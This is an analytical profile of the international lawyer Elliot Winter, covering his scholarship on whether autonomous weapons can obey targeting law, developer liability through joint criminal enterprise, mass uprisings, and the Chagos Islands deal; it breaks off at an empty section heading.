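# Elliot Winter: legal career and work on autonomous weapons

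## From government lawyer to senior lecturer at Newcastle

Elliot Winter is a senior lecturer in international law at Newcastle University in the United Kingdom. Since 2018 he has written mainly about whether armed forces can lawfully use weapons that select their own targets, and who should be held responsible when such weapons kill the wrong people. He gave evidence on the subject to a House of Lords committee in 2023. Before entering academia he practised as a lawyer and represented two governments in court.

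Winter's field is international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the parties to a war may fight and protects the people caught up in it. Winter, like other lawyers, also calls it the law of armed conflict. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This is close to the US Department of Defense's definition, which Winter quotes in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Winter's earlier paper, *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (2021), uses the definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based guardian of IHL. That definition covers weapons with autonomy in their "critical functions", meaning the selection and attack of targets. The two definitions cover much the same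 weapons, but the American one makes clearer that a person may still activate the weapon.

Three rules of IHL recur in Winter's work. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution obliges attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking a target or giving a warning. An autonomous weapon could break any of these rules. Winter's examples are a machine that targets a civilian, one that acts disproportionately and one that fails to issue the appropriate warning.

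States discuss autonomous weapons in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which they set up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 United Nations treaty. Winter cites the group's reports throughout his work.

### Legal practice and academic posts

The fullest public account of Winter's career is a short biography in Newcastle Law School's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems* (2023), a briefing on his evidence to the Lords. According to the school, he qualified as a lawyer and appeared in court for the UK and Scottish Governments before becoming an academic. The biography does not specify whether he qualified as a solicitor, barrister or advocate, and it gives no dates, courts or details of the cases. Scotland has its own courts and legal profession, so his work for the Scottish Government might suggest that he qualified there, but the biography does not confirm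 this.

Winter has taught bachelor's, master's and doctoral students in the UK and the US, though Newcastle Law School names no American university. He holds a Senior Fellowship of the Higher Education Academy, a British professional award for university teaching, and mentors and assesses colleagues who apply for one. He has also given legal training to the armed forces. The school says he has "informed UK Government and United Nations policy", but it makes this claim in a document meant to show the influence of its research and gives no detail about the United Nations work.

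Winter's biographies from Newcastle and his publishers don't mention his degrees, where he studied or a doctoral thesis, although Newcastle calls him "Dr". Nor do they list the modules he teaches or the conferences where he has spoken. Newcastle's online publications repository attaches a link to his name for ORCID, a register where researchers can record their posts and education, but no public ORCID entry has turned up. The date he joined Newcastle is not public either.

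Public sources give three different ranks for Winter. British universities traditionally promote staff from lecturer to senior lecturer, then to reader and professor; the first two are roughly equivalent to "assistant professor" and "associate professor" in America. *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (2020) lists him as a lecturer at Newcastle, and the byline of the 2021 article gives "Lecturer (Assistant Professor)". By December 2023 the school was calling him a senior lecturer. Two commentaries he wrote in late 2024 for JURIST, a legal news site with ties to the University of Pittsburgh, give "Senior Lecturer (Associate Professor)". Newcastle Law School's online staff list in August 2026 gives "Senior Lecturer in International Law / Director of Employability". A director of employability is normally responsible for preparing students for work. Newcastle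 doesn't say when he took on that role.

However, the byline on Winter's July 2026 commentary for JURIST reads "lecturer (assistant professor)", and the site's author page is titled *Commentaries by Professor Elliot Winter*. Senior lecturer is almost certainly right, because Newcastle is his employer and its list dates from within weeks of the byline. The byline could be correct only if Newcastle had demoted Winter after 2024 and promoted him again by August. More likely, someone reused an old biography, since the byline matches the rank in the 2021 article. Americans commonly use "professor" for anyone who teaches at a university, but Newcastle's list keeps the title for people who hold that rank, and Winter is not among them.

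### The route to autonomous weapons

Winter's first known article on the subject, *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (Winter, 2018), came out in the *Groningen Journal of International Law* on 31 August 2018. The article starts with driverless cars, which may face a crash in which somebody will be hurt whatever the car does. Governments seemed to Winter to be moving towards a utilitarian answer that seeks the least total harm. He asked whether the same reasoning should govern weapons, through the proportionality rule.

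In 2020, Winter published separate articles on the remaining two targeting rules. The one on distinction appeared online in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly* on 7 October, and the one on precaution appeared in the *Military Law and the Law of War Review*. A third article that year, "Pillars not Principles", was about the foundations of IHL, not weapons technology.

Winter described his 2021 article in the *University of Pittsburgh Law Review* as "something of a departure". It moved from whether the weapons can comply with the law to whether the people who program them can be criminally liable when the weapons do not. He explains that he changed subject because the value of a legal rule depends at least in part on how enforceable it is. In 2022 he returned to the question of compliance in a broader article on the principles of IHL, published in the *Journal of Conflict and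 Security Law*.

The evidence to the Lords followed in 2023. Winter's two 2026 pieces on weapons technology, the July commentary and a chapter for a Routledge book on the United Kingdom and international law, are both about human oversight. The chapter is *The UK Approach to the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Systems* (2026), and its subtitle refers to "diluting" the level of oversight required. Newcastle's repository lists the chapter as in press, with an acceptance date of 2 April 2018. That is eight years before the book's listed year and before Winter's first article on the subject appeared. The date seems very likely to be a data entry error, and it is not evidence that Winter was working on British policy in 2018.

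Neither Winter's published biographies nor the introduction to the 2021 article links the interest in weapons law to the years of government practice. In the 2018 abstract, Winter presents the subject as a problem that technology had forced on society, with autonomous machines moving "from science fiction to science fact". This explains why the topic was timely, but Winter gives no personal motive there.

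### Humanity, mass uprisings and the Chagos Islands

"Pillars not Principles", on the status of humanity and military necessity in IHL, appeared in the spring 2020 issue of the *Journal of Conflict & Security Law* (*New Issue*, 2020). Military necessity means that armed forces may do what they need to defeat the enemy, within the law, and humanity means that they should cause no suffering beyond that. Nearly everyone agrees that IHL strikes a balance between the two. There is much less agreement on what kind of thing they are, according to *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, a post on the law-of-war blog of the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein calls them "driving forces", while the Swiss scholar Marco Sassòli counts them among the principles that inspire and support the existing rules. Winter's title rejects "principles" in favour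 of "pillars". The choice of word can matter in practice, because a commander might try to invoke a free-standing principle of necessity against an inconvenient rule, whereas a pillar has effect only through the rules that lawmakers have built on it.

Winter's largest project outside weapons technology concerns the *levée en masse*, a mass uprising of ordinary people against an invader. Under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, inhabitants of unoccupied territory who spontaneously take up arms as the enemy approaches, without time to form regular units, count as combatants if they carry their arms openly and respect the laws of war. Combatants cannot be prosecuted merely for fighting and become prisoners of war if captured, but the enemy may attack them at any time.

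Winter says he changed his mind about the *levée* after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and Ukrainian civilians took up rifles and Molotov cocktails. In 2020 he had called it a "quaint notion", a remark he recalls with some embarrassment in the Lieber Institute's *The Regulation of Levées en Masse* (2026). He now objects to the word "inhabitants", which, read in the ordinary way, lets a foreign student in Kyiv join the uprising but excludes a Ukrainian who works in Warsaw and comes home to fight. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* explicitly excludes such returning citizens. Winter discusses these diaspora fighters in a 36-page journal article, *Lessons from the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2024), and has since argued in two shorter pieces that the *levée* should include them.

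In the first of these, JURIST's *International Humanitarian Law on Mass Uprisings* (2024), Winter argues that the *levée* has always rested on patriotism, and that citizenship is at least as good a sign of patriotism as residence. He also argues that the world has changed since 1949. About 281 million people, or 3.6% of humanity, lived outside their country of origin in 2020, and they can follow an invasion live and travel home quickly. Ukraine's defence minister said that 66,224 men had returned from abroad by 5 March 2022. In the 2026 post, Winter adds that fairness between the two sides matters, because an invader can enlist whomever it likes before it attacks, while a country attacked by surprise has no such chance to prepare. The convention does not require soldiers to be citizens or residents of the country they fight for, and Russia used mercenaries from the Wagner Group.

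Winter's policy argument is attractive, but his legal argument is harder to accept. He wants courts and armies to reinterpret the existing text, and relies on the rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties about readings that are "manifestly absurd or unreasonable", which is a high bar. Winter himself gives a sensible reason for the old line, which is that only people on the spot could see the enemy coming and respond in time. A line that made sense in 1949 may be outdated without being absurd, and the usual remedy for an outdated treaty is to amend it.

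The minister's figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts men who came home, and returning citizens who formally enrolled in the Ukrainian forces became combatants in the normal way. The gap that worries Winter affects those who fought before they were enrolled, and their number is unknown.

Returning citizens who fight outside a *levée* are civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. Winter calls this "the worst of all worlds" because the enemy may target them and also prosecute them on capture. But under the rule Winter himself quotes, civilians lose their protection only while they take part, whereas the enemy may attack a combatant who is asleep. Combatant status would therefore leave these fighters more exposed to attack in return for better treatment as prisoners, a trade many might gladly accept.

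Winter's writing on the Chagos Archipelago is further still from weapons law, and more openly political. Britain detached these Indian Ocean islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritian independence, and leases the largest, Diego Garcia, to the United States as a military base. On 3 October 2024 the British and Mauritian prime ministers announced that Britain would recognise Mauritian sovereignty over the whole archipelago but keep the right to run Diego Garcia for an initial 99 years. Winter responded with a three-part series opposing the handover.

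Part one, JURIST's *Chagos Archipelago Deal* (2024), is about security. Winter compares Britain to a landlord who sells a house with the tenant still in it and cannot ensure that the tenant can stay. His main worry is China, which opened a military facility in Djibouti in 2017 and has supplied Mauritius with about $1.4 billion in development finance, roughly 12% of the island's GDP. He argues that a later Mauritian government might give in to Chinese pressure. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, said the deal gave the base an "uncontested long-term future". Both men wanted the base to stay, but they disagreed over whether it is safer under British sovereignty that Mauritius disputes or under a lease that Mauritius has agreed to. Winter cites no occasion on which Mauritius threatened the base. He relies on what might happen over a century and on statements by politicians who opposed the deal,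 one of which he concedes is hearsay.

In part two, Winter argues that international law does not require the handover. The International Court of Justice had advised in February 2019 that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. Advisory opinions do not bind states, which leaves room for Winter's position, but any defence of it has to address the court's opinion. Part three discusses how Parliament could stop the deal, although Winter accepts in part one that Parliament can generally only delay a treaty and has no formal veto. The two governments signed on 22 May 2025, hours after a High Court judge ended a last-minute legal challenge. Courthouse News' report on the signing, *Chagos deal secures strategic UK-US base while leaving islanders unmoored* (2025), took the opposite view from Winter on security, describing the agreement as strengthening Western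 influence in the Indian Ocean. It also reported that many Chagossians feared the two governments had sidelined them again, a grievance Winter had raised in part one.

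## Whether autonomous weapons can obey the rules on targeting

In 2018 Winter gave "a tentative 'yes'" to the question of whether autonomous weapons could comply with the rule of proportionality. In 2020 he concluded that autonomous weapons built with the technology of the time could not comply with the rule of distinction, so using them in armed conflict would be unlawful. The second conclusion matters more in practice, since nobody can weigh the expected harm to civilians without first knowing who the civilians are. Winter had accepted this in 2018, when he called distinction a prerequisite of any proportionality assessment and left it for another article.

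### Observing, recognising and judging

The 2020 article splits distinction into three tasks, which Winter adapted from *Wired for War*, a 2009 book on military robots by the American writer P. W. Singer. An attacker has to observe what is there, recognise what it is, and judge whether the law allows an attack on it. Winter concludes that machines can do the first two tasks but not the third.

One of Winter's examples of observation is a program that the London company DeepMind built in 2013 to play Atari video games from the screen image. It learned Breakout, a game about knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, well enough to beat an expert human player. Winter describes its input as 84 × 84 pixels, or about 7,000, in four colours. DeepMind's paper describes greyscale images, and the four is the number of successive frames the program received at once. Military sensors deliver far sharper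 pictures. Winter also cites a drone that mapped a disused mine and an Airbus aircraft that took off automatically using cameras. He concludes that machines "observe at least as well as humans", and do it faster.

Winter finds in the body of the article that machines have matched people at recognition, and suggests in the abstract that they may have overtaken them. The evidence includes software that detects cancer in medical images and a weapons scanner that was 94.7% certain that an object was a rifle. It also includes a system from the Chinese company Malong Technologies that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, which is about the human level.

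These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The scanner's 94.7% is its confidence about one object, not how often it is right. Malong's figure is a true accuracy rate, but Winter's source for it is a 2017 press release, and it covers shop goods, which are easier to recognise than a soldier in camouflage half hidden by smoke.

Even an accurate classifier would do badly where fighters are rare. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 people in a town are fighters, and software labels 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly. It would flag nine or ten fighters correctly, but also about fifty civilians as fighters. A human who judged by appearance alone with the same accuracy would do no better, which is why Winter's third task is so important.

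### Fighters who do not look like fighters

The Russian seizure of Crimea shows why an autonomous weapon would need to do more than recognise uniforms. In early 2014 soldiers in green combat dress without national insignia took over key sites on the peninsula. Moscow at first called them local self-defence forces and later admitted that Russian troops had taken part. A weapon programmed to look for Russian badges would have found none. Yet Ukraine could lawfully have attacked these soldiers if it had fought back, because members of the armed forces are combatants whatever they wear. An attacker would have had to work out who they were from their weapons, vehicles and conduct. A rifle proves little, since police officers, hunters and frightened householders carry them too. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the targeting rules, requires an attacker who is in doubt to treat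 a person as a civilian.

Civilians who fight are even harder to assess, because they lose their immunity only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance, which Winter cites, sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to hurt people or damage objects that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly. Its purpose must be to support one side against the other. Firing at soldiers and delivering ammunition to the front line both qualify.

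Winter gives the example of a person who works in a toy factory by day and fights in the evening. At work this person is a civilian, and an attack would be unlawful even if a camera had matched the face to last night's gunman. The enemy may shoot when the person picks up a rifle and sets off to join an attack, but not once the person has gone home and put the rifle away. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the person is doing at that moment and for whom. Face recognition would give the same match with a known gunman at every stage, so for most of the day it would be a poor guide.

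Under the ICRC guidance, people with a lasting combat role in an organised armed group can be targeted at any time, so a worker who goes out with the same militia every evening might be a lawful target even at the workbench. To decide, an attacker has to know the person's place in the group, which a camera cannot record.

In 2020 Winter did not think machines could make such judgements. The article looks at some of the most impressive systems of the time, including DeepMind's program for the board game Go, software that screens for breast cancer and a Danish project that taught farm machines to tell weeds from crops. In each case the designers had fixed the question in advance, and someone could check the answer. Even DeepMind's Atari program stayed far below human level at games that needed a long-term strategy. Winter concluded that machine judgement "remains significantly more limited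 than our own", but he confined the finding to "current levels of technological sophistication". Because he says only that machines cannot yet comply with IHL, he is more moderate than the critics whom Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, call "techno-pessimists", who believe that machines never can.

### Proportionality as a calculation

Winter wrote the 2018 article while he was a teaching fellow at Newcastle. It compares two answers to the question of what a driverless car should do when a crash is unavoidable. A Mercedes-Benz manager had said in 2016 that the company's driverless cars would save the occupant. A German expert commission allowed programming that reduces the number of injuries, barred any weighting by age or sex, and left choices between one life and another to the driver. Neither solution suits a weapon, which has no passenger to favour and may lose contact with its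 operator if the enemy jams the signal. But Winter took the idea of counting casualties from the German rules.

He then argues that proportionality is already a utilitarian rule because it compares gain with harm. In the eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed adding up all the pleasures and pains that an act would cause and comparing them, a method known as the hedonic calculus. Winter adapts this method for weapons. People would set the value of each gain and harm before the war, and the machine would only do the arithmetic.

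The people who set up the calculation would first list every relevant gain and harm. Winter wants them to include effects by default, which might mean counting psychological injury and toxic air from burning buildings. They would then decide how broadly to measure gains and harms. Britain, Canada and many other states measure military advantage over an attack or operation as a whole, so they may count the gain from destroying an entire base rather than one tank. Winter accepts this if states measure harm just as broadly and include long-term damage to civilians' health.

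The last step is to convert everything into a common unit. Winter follows the scholars Michael Newton and Larry May in expressing military gain as lives saved and injuries prevented, which planners can compare with lives lost and injuries caused. Bentham's seven measures, including intensity, duration, certainty and the number of people affected, would help to quantify each item. Winter points out that governments already assign a value to life. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation valued a "statistical life" at $9.6 million.

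Winter asks how many prevented injuries should outweigh a death, but he leaves the answer to states. Their answer can decide whether an attack goes ahead. For example, an attack might kill one civilian and spare twelve soldiers from serious injury. If a state counts a serious injury as a tenth of a death, the attack prevents the equivalent of 1.2 deaths and causes one, so it goes ahead. If the state counts an injury as a twentieth, the attack prevents the equivalent of only 0.6 deaths, so the weapon does not fire. Winter sees this as an opportunity, because lawyers, ethicists and officers could choose the weights calmly and publish them, and states could agree to give more weight to harm. Soldiers make the same assessment in the confusion of battle, when they also want to survive.

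The legal basis is weaker than Winter suggests. The treaty forbids only "excessive" harm, and harm can be slightly greater than the expected advantage without being excessive. Winter mostly treats "excessive" and "greater than the advantage" as the same test. He also combines this test with the ban on superfluous injury, a separate rule that protects combatants from needlessly cruel weapons.

The practical difficulty is bigger, because weights chosen in advance are useless without facts about the particular attack, such as how many people are in the building and what the tank would have done tomorrow. Estimating those takes the situational awareness that Winter found missing in 2020. He seems to have become less hopeful since 2018. According to Newcastle Law School, he stressed to the Lords committee in 2023 that AI lacks the advanced reasoning to assess acceptable collateral damage or tell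 combatants from non-combatants. This is the school's paraphrase, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier tentative yes.

### Precaution

Neither Winter's 2020 article on precaution nor his broader 2022 article, "The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principles of International Humanitarian Law", appears to have an openly available text or abstract. He probably had not changed his mind about distinction by 2022, given the evidence he gave to the House of Lords in 2023.

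Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges attackers to check their targets and to choose the weapons and tactics that will do civilians the least harm. The duty to check supports Winter's argument on distinction, because if a machine cannot judge who somebody is, a person has to do it. The duty to choose the least harmful weapon can weaken his argument, and one of his critics relies on that duty.

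### Unlawful weapons or unlawful attacks

Nathan Wood, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), lists Winter among the critics who, in Wood's view, misunderstand the rule of distinction. Wood, who studies military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that the rule governs how people use weapons. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a child, and nobody thinks this makes all bombs unlawful. The commander must know a weapon's limitations and not use it where they would lead to an unlawful attack. For example, a missile that homes on radar signals may hit a civilian radar station, so the commander must consider whether one is nearby.

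Wood tests the point with an imaginary enemy headquarters in a city. Five to ten civilians work there as cleaners and secretaries, and the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside, or send in an armed autonomous drone. The drone will kill all the soldiers, but it will also shoot three to five civilians because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that the attacker may use the drone, and must prefer it to the bomb, because Article 57 requires the less harmful means.

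One objection is that the drone picks out civilians and shoots them, whereas the bomb kills them only because they are near a military target. Wood replies that a drone is not an agent and cannot "attack" anybody in the legal sense. In Wood's view, the drone carries out a process that a human started, and that human attacked the headquarters.

Winter's 2020 conclusion is too broad. Under the American definition that he adopted in 2018, autonomous weapons include Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. Phalanx does not have to distinguish civilians from combatants to shoot down a missile. In 2018 Winter set such defensive systems aside to concentrate on mobile, offensive ones, and his 2020 conclusion needs a similar limit.

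The headquarters example is easier than most of the cases that worry Winter. A human has already identified the building as military, and the attacker knows roughly how many civilians are inside and how often the drone will err. None of this is true if the same drone patrols a town in search of fighters. The commander then has no building to aim at, and the software has to tell fighters from civilians in the street. If only humans can attack, as Wood says, then a human must make that distinction before launch, without knowing whom the drone will meet. The example also leaves out other options, such as a drone with a human operator who might tell a mop from a rifle.

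Distinction does place some limits on weapons themselves. Under Additional Protocol I, an attack is also indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Wood quotes this provision and answers that the attacker can direct the drone at the headquarters, but that answer is much weaker for the drone in the town.

Wood has a better reply to the case of the toy-factory worker. A cautious program would treat everyone without a uniform as a civilian until there was conclusive evidence of direct participation, such as aiming a gun at friendly troops. The worker would be safe all day, and human soldiers often have to wait for such evidence too. The weapon would miss some people who are taking a direct part, such as a lookout or someone phoning in mortar strikes, but the law does not oblige anyone to attack them. This approach replaces a judgement that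 machines may be unable to make with one they may manage. It still requires some judgement, because a householder who points a gun at a looter is not taking part in the war.

Wounded soldiers raise a different problem. The law protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of action, and Wood argues that this depends on the information reasonably available to the attacker. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams that a pilot cannot. On this view, poor sensors limit where a commander may send an autonomous weapon but do not make the weapon unlawful. The risk is that a commander will face a lower standard because the machine he or she sent can detect very little. To prevent that, the duty of precaution has to make the commander justify choosing that machine.

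### The soldier as the standard

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, objects that critics compare the machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls fear and anger. Real soldiers in combat are subject to bias, stress and physical limits.

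Heller also thinks that critics exaggerate the need to judge people's intentions. Soldiers surrender by recognised acts, such as raising their hands or waving a white flag, and their private intentions do not matter. An enemy may fake a surrender, but fake surrenders have deceived people for centuries. Whether someone is directly participating in hostilities also usually depends on what they do. Heller accepts that there are exceptions and takes one from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The organisation expects a soldier to understand the scene and a machine to mistake the three for armed attackers. Heller questions whether the soldier would be more likely to notice that the guns were toys.

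Both Heller and Wood use Winter's article as evidence that machines can recognise uniforms. Heller repeats the Malong figure, which comes from a press release about photographs of shop goods. Wood says that machines already have the ability, and cites a 2016 think-tank report and the page of Winter's article that gives the Malong figure. The report said only that machines "may soon surpass" people at identifying objects.

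Winter could reply to Heller that soldiers' failings do not lower the legal standard. A machine that shoots civilians as often as a panicking soldier does still breaks the law, even though the soldier breaks it too. But Winter's comparison of machine judgement with "our own" depends on human judgement being reasonably good under fire, and he had written in 2018 that the fog of war clouds it.

Heller and Winter may disagree less than they appear to, because Winter found that autonomous weapons did not comply with the rules on targeting in 2020, while Heller believes it is "only a matter of time" before they comply better than soldiers do.

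### Since 2020

When Winter reached that finding, the AI systems he examined mostly did one job each. General-purpose models can now interpret images, follow long written instructions and reason through unfamiliar problems in many steps, which is much closer to what he meant by judgement. In both articles, Winter cites a survey from before any of these models existed, in which the median AI expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040.

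This does not mean that a weapon could now judge the toy-factory worker correctly. A drone may have to rely on a small onboard computer, with poor images and little time, against an enemy trying to fool it. A useful test would compare the mistakes soldiers and machines make when shown the same ambiguous scenes. Wood offers no such comparison, and Heller concedes that there is no obvious way to compare how well soldiers and machines spot a false surrender.

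Armed forces have mostly avoided the problem so far. According to the ICRC (2026), they generally use autonomous weapons against plainly military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under human supervision. Both sides in Ukraine have drones that can attack without human intervention (the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher), but Heller notes that a person normally supervises them. These uses require little of the judgement that Winter found inadequate in autonomous weapons. However, the ICRC warns that the limits on where and against what armed forces may use such weapons are loosening.

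## Whether software developers can be liable for war crimes

A court can punish a soldier who uses an autonomous weapon to murder civilians, just as it can punish one who uses a rifle. It can also punish an operator who releases a weapon among civilians knowing that it cannot tell them from combatants. Liability is harder to establish when a weapon kills civilians and nobody meant it to. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, described an autonomous weapon that sinks a cruise ship or shoots down a passenger jet although no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. Lawyers call this a responsibility gap, because the weapon has done what would be a war crime but no person is criminally liable.

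In a 2021 article, Winter considers whether software developers can be held criminally responsible, because their code largely determines which targets an autonomous weapon selects. As influence over targeting shifts from soldiers and commanders to developers, Winter thinks it "only right" that criminal responsibility should follow.

Prosecutors do not always follow such a shift in control when deciding whom to charge. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (Bo, 2024) recounts that safety investigators found failings by both Uber and the safety driver, but prosecutors charged the driver and dropped the case against the company. Influence over a weapon is also not enough to make a developer guilty, because criminal liability also depends on what a person knew and intended. A developer may shape how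 a weapon behaves without any say in where an army uses it.

### Why the ordinary routes rarely work

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains more familiar grounds for convicting a developer. Direct perpetration would cover a rogue programmer who altered a weapon's code so that it misidentified civilians as combatants. Perpetration through another person would cover the same programmer if an unsuspecting soldier launched the weapon. Winter expects both to be rare, because developers have little to gain from such sabotage and their colleagues would probably notice it.

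Aiding and abetting looks more promising, since it covers people who supply the means for a crime. Some scholars compare developers with the suppliers of Zyklon B, the poison gas used in Nazi death camps. Winter disagrees, relying on the 1999 *Tadić* appeal judgment, in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that an aider's acts must be "specifically directed" to assist a particular crime. He argues that someone who writes targeting software years before a massacre has not directed it at that massacre.

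But the tribunal's appeal judges had dropped the requirement of specific direction in 2014, in *Šainović*. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, cites that case for the rule that knowingly assisting a crime may be enough for liability under customary international law, the unwritten law that states accept as binding. The ICC is stricter, because its statute requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. So outside the ICC, aiding and abetting may be more useful than Winter allows against a developer who knows that a buyer will use the software for crimes.

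### The five criteria of JCE III

Winter's preferred solution is joint criminal enterprise (JCE), which the Yugoslavia tribunal developed because groups commit most atrocities. JCE I covers people who share a criminal plan and intend the crimes in it. JCE II covers systems of ill-treatment such as concentration camps. JCE III makes a participant in a criminal plan liable for foreseeable crimes outside it. In *Tadić*, an armed group planned to drive non-Serbs out of an area of Bosnia, and five men in a village there were killed. The appeal judges convicted one member of the group for the killings because deaths were a foreseeable result of the plan, although nobody had proved that he killed the men himself.

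In *Stakić* (2006), the appeal judges rejected co-perpetration, a rival theory that the trial judges had used, and applied JCE instead. Winter mistakenly says they rejected JCE I. The error makes little difference to his argument, because few developers intend the crimes that JCE I covers. He takes five criteria for JCE III from the same judgment. A hypothetical case can illustrate these criteria.

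A general plans to drive civilians out of a border district by destroying their homes, which is a war crime. Autonomous drones will do the demolition, and their software is supposed to hold fire if it detects people. A colonel sends the drones to a village, knowing that families have refused to leave and that the software often misses people indoors. The drones kill thirty villagers. Anna, an army programmer who had read the general's plan and supported it, wrote the targeting software. Ben, who works for a defence contractor and has a desk in Anna's unit, wrote the part that detects people. Clara, who works for a commercial firm, wrote route-finding code for delivery drones, and the army bought that code off the shelf.

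The members of the group must share a common criminal purpose, meaning a plan that amounts to or involves a crime. Expelling the villagers qualifies. The members need no formal organisation, and the UN tribunal for Rwanda accepted in *Karemera* that they may never even have met. Anna clearly belongs to the group. Winter would probably include Ben, because he works so closely with the army, but not Clara. *Tadić* also required an intention to further the group's criminal purpose. Winter omits this requirement from his criteria, although it would protect many programmers. Ben, for example, did not share the purpose if he thought the drones were for defending the border.

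Somebody in the group must commit a crime outside that purpose, which Winter calls a "spin-off" crime. The plan was to destroy houses, not to kill anyone, so the villagers' deaths qualify if prosecutors can prove the colonel guilty of them. According to Winter, the case against the programmers fails if the case against the colonel fails.

Foreseeability requires that a reasonable person in the accused's position could have foreseen the crime as a natural consequence of the plan. In *Stakić*, the local authorities assigned a platoon made up largely of convicted criminals to escort Muslim prisoners, and the trial judges held that anyone who knew this had to expect serious harm. Winter wants courts to presume that military programmers can foresee crimes outside the plan and that commercial programmers cannot, with no presumption either way for contractors. That would count against Anna and help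 Clara. But the presumption against Anna would be hard to use at the ICC, whose statute forbids placing the burden of proof on the accused.

Some scholars argue that autonomous weapons are too unpredictable for anyone to foresee their crimes. Winter replies that machine learning may make them more predictable than soldiers, citing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which won 99.8% of its games against other programs. But a high win rate doesn't make a program's moves predictable, and AlphaGo became famous for moves that no expert expected. Winter has a better answer in *Stakić*, where the judges asked only whether serious harm was likely, not whether anyone could foresee a particular death.

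The accused must also have personally known that the crime was possible and gone ahead anyway. Winter distinguishes work on critical systems, which can kill or injure, from work on systems such as navigation and fuel monitoring. People who program a weapon to recognise uniforms or estimate civilian casualties are likely to know its weaknesses. Anna and Ben probably knew that the software missed people indoors, but Clara may not even have known that her code was in a weapon.

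**Action in furtherance of the purpose.** The accused must have made a significant contribution to the plan, which can be lawful in itself, such as writing code. Winter takes this standard from *Milutinović* (2009) and prefers it to a Rwandan ruling that any contribution is enough, "no matter how insignificant". Staying silent would not normally count as a significant contribution, because most programmers are easy to replace and have no authority over the plan. Proving who did what would be difficult because thousands of people may have worked on a weapon. Winter suggests that each weapon should carry a black box to record its actions, and that states and companies should keep lists of contributors, like the credits of a film. He admits that states are unlikely to do this unless others do too.

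A court that applied JCE III would probably convict Anna and acquit Clara. Its verdict on Ben would depend on whether he knew about the plan to expel the villagers and meant to help with it.

### Lawful wars and honest mistakes

Most weapons programmers are not in Anna's position. Suppose that the general only wants to repel an invasion, and the colonel sends the drones against buildings that enemy troops are using, but the same software flaw kills the same families. There is no criminal plan, so JCE III cannot apply to any of the programmers, however well Anna knew about the flaw. Winter accepts that a lawful plan "which later goes awry" is not enough. Yet he says military developers would belong to the group because their common purpose will probably be to prepare to fight enemy forces, which is lawful. One of his other examples, a targeted killing, has the same problem, because killing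 an enemy commander can be lawful.

Suppose that the plan is criminal again, but the colonel has good reason to believe that the village is empty. The colonel is not guilty of killing the villagers, so there is no spin-off crime for which the programmers could share liability. Coco makes this objection, which is the most damaging one because JCE III was supposed to fill this responsibility gap. Winter says that an unlawful attack would count as a spin-off crime "whether by design or by accident", but a pure accident is not a war crime. He also says that prosecutors must prove the direct perpetrator's guilty state of mind. JCE III can therefore spread liability to Anna only if someone, such as the colonel, has committed the crime. In the abstract, Winter claims that the doctrine can avoid a responsibility gap. In the body of the article he claims, more accurately, that it can "partially fill"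 one.

Prosecutors would also struggle to find a court that applies JCE III. The ICC does not accept it, and the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, which did, have closed. Judges at the UN-backed tribunal in Cambodia refused to apply it because they found it had not been part of customary law in the 1970s. Coco doubts that many states have put it into their own legislation. Winter acknowledges that its status is disputed but argues that its usefulness is a reason to accept it. However, customary law comes from what states do and accept as binding, not from a doctrine's usefulness.

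Critics also think JCE leads to too many convictions. One joked that it stands for "just convict everybody", and Daniele Amoroso and Benedetta Giordano say JCE III comes close to "guilt by association". Winter replies that the five criteria together protect blameless people, and that international criminal law has been too weak rather than too strong. When he wrote, the ICC counted only ten convictions. This low number is a reason to prosecute more suspects, but it does not show that programmers covered by a broader rule would deserve conviction.

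His reply to another critic, Mohamed Badar, is weaker. Badar finds it perverse that prosecutors must prove more knowledge against someone who aids a crime than against a member of a JCE. Winter answers that aiding and abetting is the more serious offence, so it should be harder to prove. But the Yugoslavia tribunal treated members of a JCE as having committed the crime themselves, and generally gave aiders lower sentences. Anna could therefore face the more serious conviction on proof of less knowledge, which is the result Badar objects to.

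### Developers as commanders

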